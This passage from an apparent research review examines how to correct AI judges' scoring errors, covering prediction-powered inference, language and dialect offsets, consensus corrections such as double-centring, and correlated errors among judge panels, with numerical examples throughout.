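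Shrinkage works well on average across groups, which is what Li and Ignatiadis set out to optimise, but it can work badly for the most unusual group. Suppose τ is 0.05 but the shared correction leaves one group with an error of 0.18. With a weight of 0.24 on its own labels, that group would still have an error of about 0.14 on average. A separate correction would serve it better, despite being noisier. An evaluator with 25 labels would struggle to know this in advance, because a measured gap of 0.18 is only two standard errors from zero.

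Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, also accept some bias in return for less noise. They estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample. This lowered the squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A stratified version beat the strongest alternative by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where labels were scarce. Its strata were bands of the judge's confidence, so these gains are in estimating the overall failure rate and don't show how well the method would work for a particular language or dialect.

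### Choosing which items people label

An evaluator who knows each item's group before labelling begins can have more items from a small group labelled. In the example of 500 labels and a 5% group, moving 75 labels from the majority to the small group raises the group's total from 25 to 100 and halves the standard error of its correction, from 0.09 to 0.045. The overall standard error rises only from 0.020 to 0.021, provided the evaluator still weights each group by its true share of the items.

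Rules designed to give the best overall estimate don't make that trade. Fisch and colleagues' optimal rule assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the gap between human labels and weighted judge scores. If that standard deviation is the same in every stratum, a 5% group gets 25 of 500 labels. If it is twice as large in that group as elsewhere, the group gets about 48.

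Nobody knows these standard deviations before collecting labels, so evaluators may estimate them from the judge's confidence. Liu and colleagues found that this helped for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes in squared error ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave almost perfect scores to a band of answers of which people accepted only 77%. The estimated uncertainty there was low, so the rule cut the band's labels from 25 to five. The same could happen to a dialect that a judge confidently misreads, leaving the evaluator few labels to reveal the mistake.

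More elaborate selection doesn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues tested a method that picks individual items after a small pilot round. It beat random selection within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple proportionate sampling across score bands for only four. *Metric Match*, a 2026 method, selects texts using scores from several models as stand-ins for human labels. It tries to find a subset that accurately represents how the judge's scores relate to human scores, which is again a goal for the collection as a whole.

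### Which estimator does better with few labels

The evidence favours PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen for estimating an overall average with its own random sample of labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI has less random error than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ improves on both. The corrected intervals mentioned earlier, with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30, came from PPI++ and equivalent methods, using 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. On the same data, the intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, and an interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate.

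Even the best of these was no narrower than an interval from human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near one half, the standard formula gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Rogan–Gladen. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an average of the same number of human labels. Even in the most favourable case, a judge that recognises good and bad answers equally well must be right at least 85% of the time for Rogan–Gladen to beat that average. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

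Skipping the correction is still risky. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false findings and that, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and human raters agreed almost perfectly.

Rogan–Gladen is attractive because it can be applied to a group with no labels of its own, assuming the judge's error rates are the same there. Checking that assumption requires labels from the group, and the correction can be wrong even when the check is favourable. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the difference in judge quality between the two models' answers was not statistically significant for either judge. Yet with the shared Rogan–Gladen correction, the first model was estimated to be behind by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, when it was actually ahead by 0.003. Both intervals excluded the true difference.

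### Whether the intervals hold within groups

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, a property called coverage. No study seems to have measured the coverage of these corrected intervals for subgroups such as speakers of one language, though the searches for one were not exhaustive.

Researchers have measured coverage, or how often an interval contains the true value, for individual AI systems. Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six models separately, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their 95% intervals contained each model's true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. Coverage was lower when Liu and colleagues used early labels to decide where to collect more. Their best rule for doing this lowered the squared error for 17 of 19 systems, but its coverage was between 88.09% and 93.54%. On Fiedler's biology questions, three of the four PPI++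 intervals did not contain the true difference between the models.

Studies that break results down by task type may not give uncertainty intervals for each type. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a judge passed a reliability test on 485 tasks taken together. But on the tasks that required precise instruction-following, only 58 of 154 judgments clearly favoured the answer that the source data preferred, while 91 were neutral. The paper reports these as descriptive figures, without subgroup intervals.

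If an evaluator applied the overall correction and its interval to a group, coverage could be far too low. For example, if 500 labels give a standard error of 0.02, the interval extends about 0.04 either side of the estimate. If the correction leaves the group with an error of 0.05, the interval contains the group's true value only about 29% of the time. With 2,000 labels drawn in the same way, the standard error falls to 0.01 and coverage drops to about 0.1%, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

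## How judges' errors differ between languages

A shared correction harms nobody if the judge makes the same average error in every language. Researchers can test whether it does by showing a judge the same answer in many languages and comparing the scores. Most experiments find that the errors differ between languages, but they are of different kinds, and subtracting a number from the scores corrects only one kind.

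Suppose native speakers give a poor answer 2 points and a good answer 4. A judge that gives them 3 and 5 has an offset, and subtracting 1 corrects both scores. A judge that gives both answers 3 has weak discrimination. Its average is already correct, and adding or subtracting a constant would leave the two scores equal. A judge that gives 2 and 4 under one wording of its instructions and 4 and 2 under another is inconsistent, but its average is also correct under both wordings.

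### Scores that run high in some languages

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of GPT-4's ratings with those of native speakers. GPT-4 and three native-speaking annotators rated each of 7,373 machine-written texts in nine languages. On measures that ran from 0 to 2, such as how natural the text sounded, GPT-4 gave most texts a 2, even when the annotators disagreed or gave lower scores. This tendency was clearest in languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Czech. In English, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another, at 0.97 against 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. In Japanese, the figures were 0.78 and 0.91.

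Most of the texts were good, so a judge that always gave a score of 2 would have matched people's scores most of the time. The nine languages included no low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models.

According to the literature survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), Watts and others (2024) found that AI judges working in South Asian languages agreed less with people when scoring answers directly than when comparing two answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. An offset would produce this pattern, because it changes every score in a language but cancels when the judge compares two answers in that language. The pattern could also arise if direct scoring is harder.

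*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured the offsets more directly, using M-RewardBench, a collection of better and worse answers translated from English into 22 other languages. Four AI judges and four reward models scored the answers in all 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were among the highest, and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. The reward models ranked the languages similarly. Their scores tended to be higher for languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Two further judges had wider gaps between languages, of 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B.

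The experiment had no human scores for each language, but the error left by a shared correction can still be calculated if a faithful translation deserves the same score as the original. Under that assumption, the true average, h, is the same in every language. The judge's average is h + b_g in language g and h + b over all languages, where b_g is its bias in that language and b is its average bias. Subtracting b from every score therefore leaves an average error of b_g − b in language g. When two languages are 0.5 points apart, any single shift leaves at least one of them wrong by at least 0.25 points. For Qwen3-32B's widest range between languages, that minimum is 0.64 points. The experiment can't establish which language has the right score, since Hindi may be too high or Italian too low.

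Developers usually check reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. This check misses the offset between languages because both answers in a pair are in the same language. On safety questions, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when a single cut-off was set at the median score, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. An answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

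Giving each language its own offset closed 60.9% of the gap in acceptance rates on average. Some of the gap remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others and the shift varied in size between answers. Separate offsets also require knowing each text's language, or its dialect, such as African American English. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. Applying the English cut-off to the mixed texts raised the share accepted from 50% to 75%.

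Comparing the judges with one another wouldn't solve the problem either, because nearly all of them placed Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top. Double-centring, which uses agreement among judges as its standard for correction, could therefore leave the shared part of the shift in place.

The cause is only partly clear. Reward scores were higher in languages whose text was harder for the underlying models to predict, which suggests that the models score more leniently when they are less certain. But language still helped to predict the scores after Zhou and colleagues controlled for this difficulty, and within a single language, less predictable chat answers tended to score lower.

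### A judge panel with no average error in low-resource languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, gives a different result. AI models translated English sentences into another language and back. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged how well the meaning had survived, scoring each result against the original from 1 to 5. To check these judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips, a third from each resource level, without seeing the judges' scores.

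The table compares the panel's average with the linguists'. The last column shows what would happen if a developer subtracted the mean error of −0.21, which would add 0.21 to every score.

| Languages | Correlation with linguists | Judges minus linguists | After one shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.80 | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| Mid-resource | 0.77 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Low-resource | 0.78 | 0.00 | +0.21 |

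The judges ranked round-trip translations through low-resource languages as well as those through high-resource ones, and their average score for the low-resource languages was exactly right. This counts against any general rule that AI judges do worst in low-resource languages. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this study has human scores at every resource level, so readers can tell which of the judges' scores were wrong.

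Raising every score by the same 0.21 points would bring the high- and mid-resource scores closer to the linguists' and cut the average squared group error from 0.069 to 0.023. But it would make the low-resource scores, the only ones that were right on average, too high. More poor translations would then pass a fixed quality threshold in the languages where translation is already weakest. The gap between the judges' scores for high- and low-resource languages would also still be 0.29 points too small. Burkert and colleagues point out that the overall error doesn't affect their ranking of models, since the same panel scores them all.

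The difference between the groups is probably not just chance. The typical error on a single item was about 0.65 to 0.75 points in either direction. If errors follow a bell curve, each group's average has a standard error of about 0.08 to 0.1, so the gap of 0.29 is more than two standard errors from zero. In low-resource languages, the judges' high and low errors averaged out to zero, but the judges were still off by 0.64 points on a typical item.

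Burkert and colleagues' sampling may explain part of the pattern. At each resource level, they took equal numbers of items from four bands of the judges' scores. Most round trips through high-resource languages are good, so a low score there is more likely to be too harsh. Taking as many low scores as high ones would therefore overrepresent overly harsh scores in the high-resource sample, and the judges' error in those languages could be smaller in ordinary use. The explanation isn't complete, since the mid-resource languages had the largest error, but it is a reason not to apply the 0.21 as it stands. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the items being scored, and this sample wasn't random.

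M-GATE's judges also compared only English text, so their results can't show that an AI judge reads Tigrinya or Dzongkha well. The results show that a test can avoid some of the difficulty this way, although a poor translation can sometimes become good English when it is translated back.

### Judges that can't tell good text from bad

M-GATE's grammar test gives better evidence of how well models read other languages. Linguists wrote 100 sentences for each language, half of them with a grammatical error, and each model was asked whether each sentence contained one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model averaged 0.36. The three models that served as M-GATE's translation judges averaged 0.02, −0.15 and −0.23. Models accepted faulty sentences more often than they flagged correct ones.

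Those scores exaggerate the problem, because Burkert and colleagues kept only sentences that at least two of five other models had misjudged, then chose the hardest. On sentences not selected for difficulty, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Each language also had its own sentences, so the scores don't establish whether models are worse at grammar in one language than another. But the results show that a model can agree closely with people when comparing English texts and still miss errors that a careful native reader would catch.

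Hada and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's score for linguistic acceptability fell when they shuffled a tenth of the words in a text. For documents written from a short prompt, the score never fell in Chinese or Japanese. They suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive to shuffling in these languages, or that flexible word order may make the shuffling less damaging.

Pairwise accuracy measures more directly how well a judge distinguishes better responses from worse ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested judges and reward models on three benchmarks: the English RewardBench, its multilingual extension M-RewardBench, and MM-Eval, a separate multilingual test. The table gives the percentage of pairs that four of these models judged correctly.

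| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 85.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 88.1 | 77.5 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.7 | 88.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 86.1 | 82.2 |

On M-RewardBench, all four models came within three percentage points of their English accuracy. This is evidence against a large drop in their ability to tell better responses from worse ones across most of the 23 languages. Accuracy was lower on MM-Eval, but its questions are different, so language alone may not explain the drop. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B were almost level on M-RewardBench but ten points apart on MM-Eval, so how the models compare depends heavily on the test.

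An average over languages can also hide a serious failure in a few of them. A judge that was right 90% of the time in 20 languages and 55% of the time in three others would average about 85%, close to GPT-4o's result on M-RewardBench.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o seldom wrongly preferred machine-translated text to human writing in high-resource languages, but did so much more often in low-resource ones. They gave it 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. Each pair contained a human-written text and a version of it that had been machine-translated into another language and back. They counted only the pairs where GPT-4o chose the same text in both orders. It tended to prefer text whose internal representation was closer to English, and text that was easier to predict from an English translation.

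An offset cannot correct this error, even if it is fitted separately to each language, because both texts are in the same language and receive the same adjustment. The error would also affect training because it depends on a feature of the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead retrained the judge to separate signs of translation from the information it needs to assess quality. In one test, the retrained judge favoured the machine version in 8.3% of its consistent choices, compared with 24.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the human text was always better and did not have native speakers judge the pairs, so some of GPT-4o's choices may have been defensible.

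A preference for translated text might also have raised some scores in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where all the non-English text was translated. It can't fully explain the scores, because the French and Italian translations scored near the bottom.

### Different verdicts on the same answer

Fu and Liu (2025) tested how consistent five judges were on parallel material in 25 languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports that the judges' average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.3, and lower for low-resource languages. Neither multilingual training nor larger models improved agreement.

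A kappa of 0.3 between a judge's scores for the same answers in different languages doesn't show how much a correction would help. Agreement can be low because the judge is always half a point more generous in Hindi than in French, or because its scores vary at random. A separate offset for each language would fix the constant difference but not the random variation.

Mehrabi and colleagues found that the offset can depend on the instructions. They tested four open models in 27 languages with nine prompting methods, mostly on human-written reference texts. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered that of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, by 0.32. The largest drop was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. An offset estimated with English instructions could therefore be badly wrong after a developer translates them.

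The judges also disagreed about which prompts led to higher scores. The rank correlation between judges averaged 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages but only 0.04 for those in low-resource languages. A developer who chose a prompt by testing it with one judge in English would have little reason to expect the same effect with another judge in Wolof or Twi.

Mehrabi and colleagues also provide some evidence against a large role for language. Across all their scores, language accounted for 4.3% of the variation and the choice of judge for 8.7%. On translation tasks, language appeared to account for 32.5%, but this fell to 3.0% when they excluded the one collection of machine translations, whose quality did differ between languages. Much of the apparent language effect may therefore have come from judges correctly giving worse translations lower scores. However, the reference texts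 for translation and question answering averaged above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for scores to differ between languages.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess 356 pairs of questions and answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Most of the pairs concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the rest concerned violence and other overt harms. For answers about overt harms, four judges' verdicts on whether the answer was safe agreed across languages at 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the other answers, no judge's measured agreement exceeded 0.58.

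High raw agreement between languages can be misleading. Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages for 98.67% of the decision and advice answers, but its agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 because it gave nearly all the answers the same verdict. GPT-4o-mini gave every one of these answers the same verdict in every language, which is no evidence that it can tell safe advice from unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to check the verdicts against, and machine translation errors may account for some of the changed verdicts.

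### How often researchers check the judge in each language

Only human labels in a language can reveal all three faults in that language, and researchers often don't use them. The survey that describes Watts and others' work searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, and found 33 papers that used an AI judge to assess answers in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one of the languages they used. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight made no direct check.

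The figure of 23 includes judges that passed a test in only one language, so it overstates how many passed in the languages where researchers used them. Mendonca and others (2024) built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. We can't tell from those ratings whether the judge makes the same error in the other four languages.

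Three of the eight papers with no check judged answers in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as its only judge of Nepali and cited earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Another treated an AI judge's preferences as the correct labels in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba. The third used three AI judges to score answers to questions in Yoruba.

The survey recommends comparing judges with people on a representative sample in each language. If errors vary as much as they did in M-GATE, estimating a language's offset from 25 human labels would leave a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is too imprecise to detect many of the differences that Zhou and colleagues found. Using 100 labels per language would roughly halve the margin, but the 23 languages of M-RewardBench would require 2,300 labels.

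## Corrections that take agreement among judges as the standard

Human labels in every language are expensive, and some corrections use agreement among AI judges instead. Several judges score the same answers, and the correction treats a judge's deviation from the rest of the panel as error. This can remove a mistake that only one judge makes. But if every judge underrates Swahili answers by the same amount, that shared bias causes no deviation, so the correction doesn't remove it.

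### Double-centring step by step

Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, use a standard statistical operation called double-centring. Every judge must score every task in every language. They model the score that judge b gives to task t in language ℓ as

S(t, ℓ, b) = μ(t) + α(b) + β(ℓ, b) + γ(t, ℓ) + ε

Here μ(t) depends on the task, α(b) is the judge's general level, γ(t, ℓ) is any effect of a task and language that all judges share, and ε is random noise. The correction targets β(ℓ, b), a judge's particular tendency to score one language high or low. It has three steps:

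1. Average each judge's scores in each language over all the tasks, which gives S̄(ℓ, b).
2. Estimate β̂(ℓ, b) = S̄(ℓ, b) − S̄(·, b) − S̄(ℓ, ·) + S̄(·, ·), where a dot marks an average over all languages or all judges.
3. Subtract β̂(ℓ, b) from every score that the judge gave in that language.

Suppose two judges score the same tasks in English and Swahili.

| Language | Judge A | Judge B | Average | A corrected | B corrected |
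|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Swahili | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

For judge A in English, β̂ is 80 − 70 − 75 + 70 = 5, so A's score falls to 75. The other three estimates are 5 or −5, and after correction the judges agree in both languages.

The ten-point gap between the languages is still there. It may reflect worse answers in Swahili. But if people would give 75 in both languages, the judges underrate the Swahili answers by 10 points on average, and the correction doesn't fix that error. Judge B's Swahili score, which was 5 points too low, is now 10 too low. If people would instead give 70 in both languages, judge B was right before the correction, and its scores are now 5 points too high in English and 5 too low in Swahili.

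In general, a corrected judge's error in a language is its own average error over all languages, plus the panel's average error in that language, minus the panel's average error overall. Removing each judge's own average error as well would still leave the last two terms. Their difference is the earlier b_g − b, calculated for the whole panel instead of a single judge.

### What the results measure

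Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on 55 software-engineering tasks in eight languages, with six judges scoring from 0 to 100. They ranked the judges by average score in each language, and the order of 7 of the 15 pairs reversed between languages. GPT-4o's average was 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish.

The correction raised the average rank correlation between languages from 0.650 to 0.902, where 1 means the same order in every language. These rankings came from tasks that were not used to estimate the correction.

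All the judges scored the same work, so a judge's rank here shows how high it scores compared with the others. A more consistent ranking therefore doesn't mean that the scores are more accurate. The correction makes the gap between any two judges the same in every language, so on the tasks used to fit it, the ranking would be perfectly consistent even if the scores were random. The result on new tasks does show that the judges' tendencies are fairly stable from one task to another, which makes them worth estimating. But the ranking could be just as consistent if a judge made the same errors about Swahili on every task.

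A second result has the same limitation. The judge chosen as best after the correction matched a reference choice in every case, compared with 68.5% of cases before it, but the reference came from applying the same kind of correction to the test tasks.

Only the experiment on M-RewardBench, the multilingual collection of better and worse answers, used an outside standard. Mahmood and colleagues had five judges score both answers in 100 pairs in each of seven languages. They averaged the judges' margins between the two answers and checked whether the panel favoured the one that the benchmark marks as better. Agreement with the benchmark rose from 68.7% to 76.6%, and the 95% interval for the gain was 6.0 to 9.9 percentage points.

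This 7.9-point gain is their best evidence of correctness, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula. Within each language, the estimates β̂ add up to zero over the judges, so subtracting them can't change the panel's average. In the example above, the average is 75 in English and 65 in Swahili both before and after the correction. The panel's average margin on each M-RewardBench pair should also stay the same, and so should its choice. Some of the gain might come from exact ties, which counted as failures, if computer rounding turned them into tiny preferences. Mahmood and colleagues don't explain the gain, and until someone does, it is weak support for the method.

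The benchmark's labels are also a limited standard for any one language. *M-RewardBench* (2024) reports that they come from the English original. When speakers of Indonesian and Spanish gave their own preferences on 50 sampled pairs, the Indonesian speaker sometimes preferred the answer that the label did not favor. Mahmood and colleagues report one agreement figure for all seven languages together. Like other pairwise checks, their check does not detect any shift between languages.

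### A shift that all the judges share

Mahmood and colleagues state that their method can't detect a shift common to all judges. They warn that treating the corrected rankings as the truth could entrench such a shift, and recommend adding a human check where fairness matters.

Zhou and colleagues' translated answers show that the shift can happen in practice. The table lists their four AI judges' average scores for chat answers in Hindi and Italian, on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds the gap that double-centring would leave.

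| Judge | Hindi | Italian | Gap before | Gap after double-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 4.64 | 4.53 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.01 | 3.41 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| M-Prometheus | 3.75 | 2.59 | 1.16 | 0.53 |

If the translations are faithful, the gap between the two languages should be zero. Double-centring would more than halve the gap for M-Prometheus, the only one of the four judges trained specifically for multilingual judging. But it would make the gap nearly five times as large for Aya Expanse, which scored the two languages almost equally. The judges' shifts are much more alike in direction than in size. Some pairs of judges had average scores across languages that were almost uncorrelated, so the method also has a good deal of judge-specific error to remove.

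Mahmood and colleagues' other main concern is that the method may remove differences that reflect real skill. If one judge is better at Arabic than the rest, its Arabic scores may differ from theirs because it detects faults that they miss. Double-centring can't distinguish this from bias. Mahmood and colleagues advise using the correction only when the aim is one ranking of judges for all languages, and otherwise treating it as a check on how much the results depend on such differences.

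The smaller estimates may also be due to chance. With 55 tasks, the 95% margin of error that covers all 48 combinations of judge and language at once is about 10 points. GPT-5.4's estimate for Swahili (+8.39) is within that margin, while GPT-4o's estimate for Spanish (−20.61) is well outside it.

### Training judges to agree

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) applies the same principle to choices between two answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers. Each judge's choices give every model an Elo rating, a score that rises with each win and falls with each loss. A small neural network then adjusts how far each comparison moves the ratings and can record a win as a probability. Its training target is the average of the ten judges' original ratings.

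The network also receives measures of how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the prompt, which help it detect a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Consensus works well for this bias because each judge favours a different model, so the errors partly cancel. On 100 new prompts with human labels, the spread between judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. The plain average of the judges' original ratings had an even higher correlation, 0.89, so someone who can run all ten judges may not need the network.

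When the researchers retrained the network without the measures based on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, with 66.2% less spread than at the start. Choosing by agreement alone would have favored this version, even though the judges' correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below the uncorrected figure. The researchers call this a "false consensus".

They also acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share. They argue theoretically that moving every judge towards the average can't increase the judges' total error, but it needn't decrease it either. Suppose three judges score a dialect 10 points too low and a fourth scores it correctly. Moving all four to their average makes each 7.5 points too low. The total error is still 30 points, but none of the judges is accurate any more.

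*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) defines a judge's bias as its distance from the average of the other judges. Including the judge's own scores in that average would understate its bias, by 20% in a panel of five. But this definition still doesn't protect an accurate minority. In the same example, the accurate judge would appear 10 points too generous, while each of the others would appear only 3.3 points too harsh.

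### How often judges make the same mistakes

Whether the errors cancel depends on how strongly they are correlated. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the panel holds about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

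Majority voting therefore helped little. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. The one exception was an unstable method that closed more of the gap on one dataset but did worse than simple voting on another.

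Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since the people often disagreed with one another. But even on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

More accurate judges still share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The error correlation was only 0.21 among ten judges built from five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the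 same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Using different kinds of judges may not make their errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors. The judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human labels.

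In a specialised field, the majority can outvote the models that answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, which could be identified only with the answer key, was right on 90.5%.

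### When agreement can stand in for human labels

Agreement is better evidence when a question has a checkable answer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores, between two judges' scores, and between a judge's scores and a rater's.

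| Quality scored | Two human raters | Two judges | Judge and human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the task's requirements, which are mostly checkable, the judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. On the other two qualities, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Someone who saw only how well the judges agreed with one another might trust their scores on all three.

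Averaging more judges produced a similar pattern. Two judges were enough to match a human rater on the task's requirements. On linguistic acceptability, Mukherjee and colleagues' projection for an unlimited number of such judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 with the other raters, compared with 0.43 for a person. On hallucinations, the projected shortfall was only about 0.01, so a large panel might be nearly good enough.

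The judges' agreement with one another exceeded their agreement with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu, so a panel that passed a human check in Telugu could still fail one in Bengali. Agreement was also measured by correlation, which ignores constant shifts, so a panel could do well on this measure and still score a whole language too low.

Some errors that judges share have a known direction. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges tend to accept invalid answers, and that majority voting doesn't correct this. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer helped, but the researchers still needed correct labels to estimate and remove the remaining bias.

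Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of trusted labels, which can reveal how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. To find a shift in one language, those labels must cover answers in that language, and the evaluator must examine them separately. In the two-judge example, suppose people would give 75 in both languages. Checking the Swahili scores alone would show that the panel is 10 points too low, and adding 10 to those scores would correct both judges. Pooling the two languages equally would lead the evaluator to add only 5 to every score, leaving the Swahili scores 5 points too low and the English scores 5 points too high.

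## African American English in reward models

Checking the scores separately in each language can still miss an error that affects one dialect. African American English has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. In "he be working", for example, "be" shows that the action is habitual.

### Lower accuracy on converted questions

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a set of English questions that each have a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843, and converted every remaining question and answer into African American English using automatic rules, ten that changed the grammar and ten that changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. If the conversion preserves the meaning, the better answer to each question should still be the better one.

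The models scored the better answer higher for 70% to 89% of the questions in the mainstream English originals. Every model did worse on the converted versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One question asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. One model correctly scored a refusal higher in the mainstream English version, but scored the answer "1234" higher in the converted version.

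Adding a constant to the scores can't fix this, because the models are weak at telling good answers from bad ones in African American English. Their training data gives them few chances to learn how. A dialect classifier found about as little African American English in the public data used to train 13 of the models as in the mainstream RewardBench answers.

### Which version gets the higher reward

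Mire and colleagues also compared the rewards for the two versions of the same text. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the average difference in standard deviations. On the converted answers, all 17 models gave mainstream English higher rewards on average, with d between 0.44 and 1.03.

The results were mixed on 2,365 pairs written by people. Most began as tweets in African American English, which people rewrote in mainstream English. Six models gave significantly higher rewards to the mainstream versions, nine gave significantly higher rewards to the originals, and two showed no significant preference. A second analysis used the classifier to measure how strongly each text resembled the dialect. Nine models gave lower rewards to texts that resembled it more, and eight gave them higher rewards.

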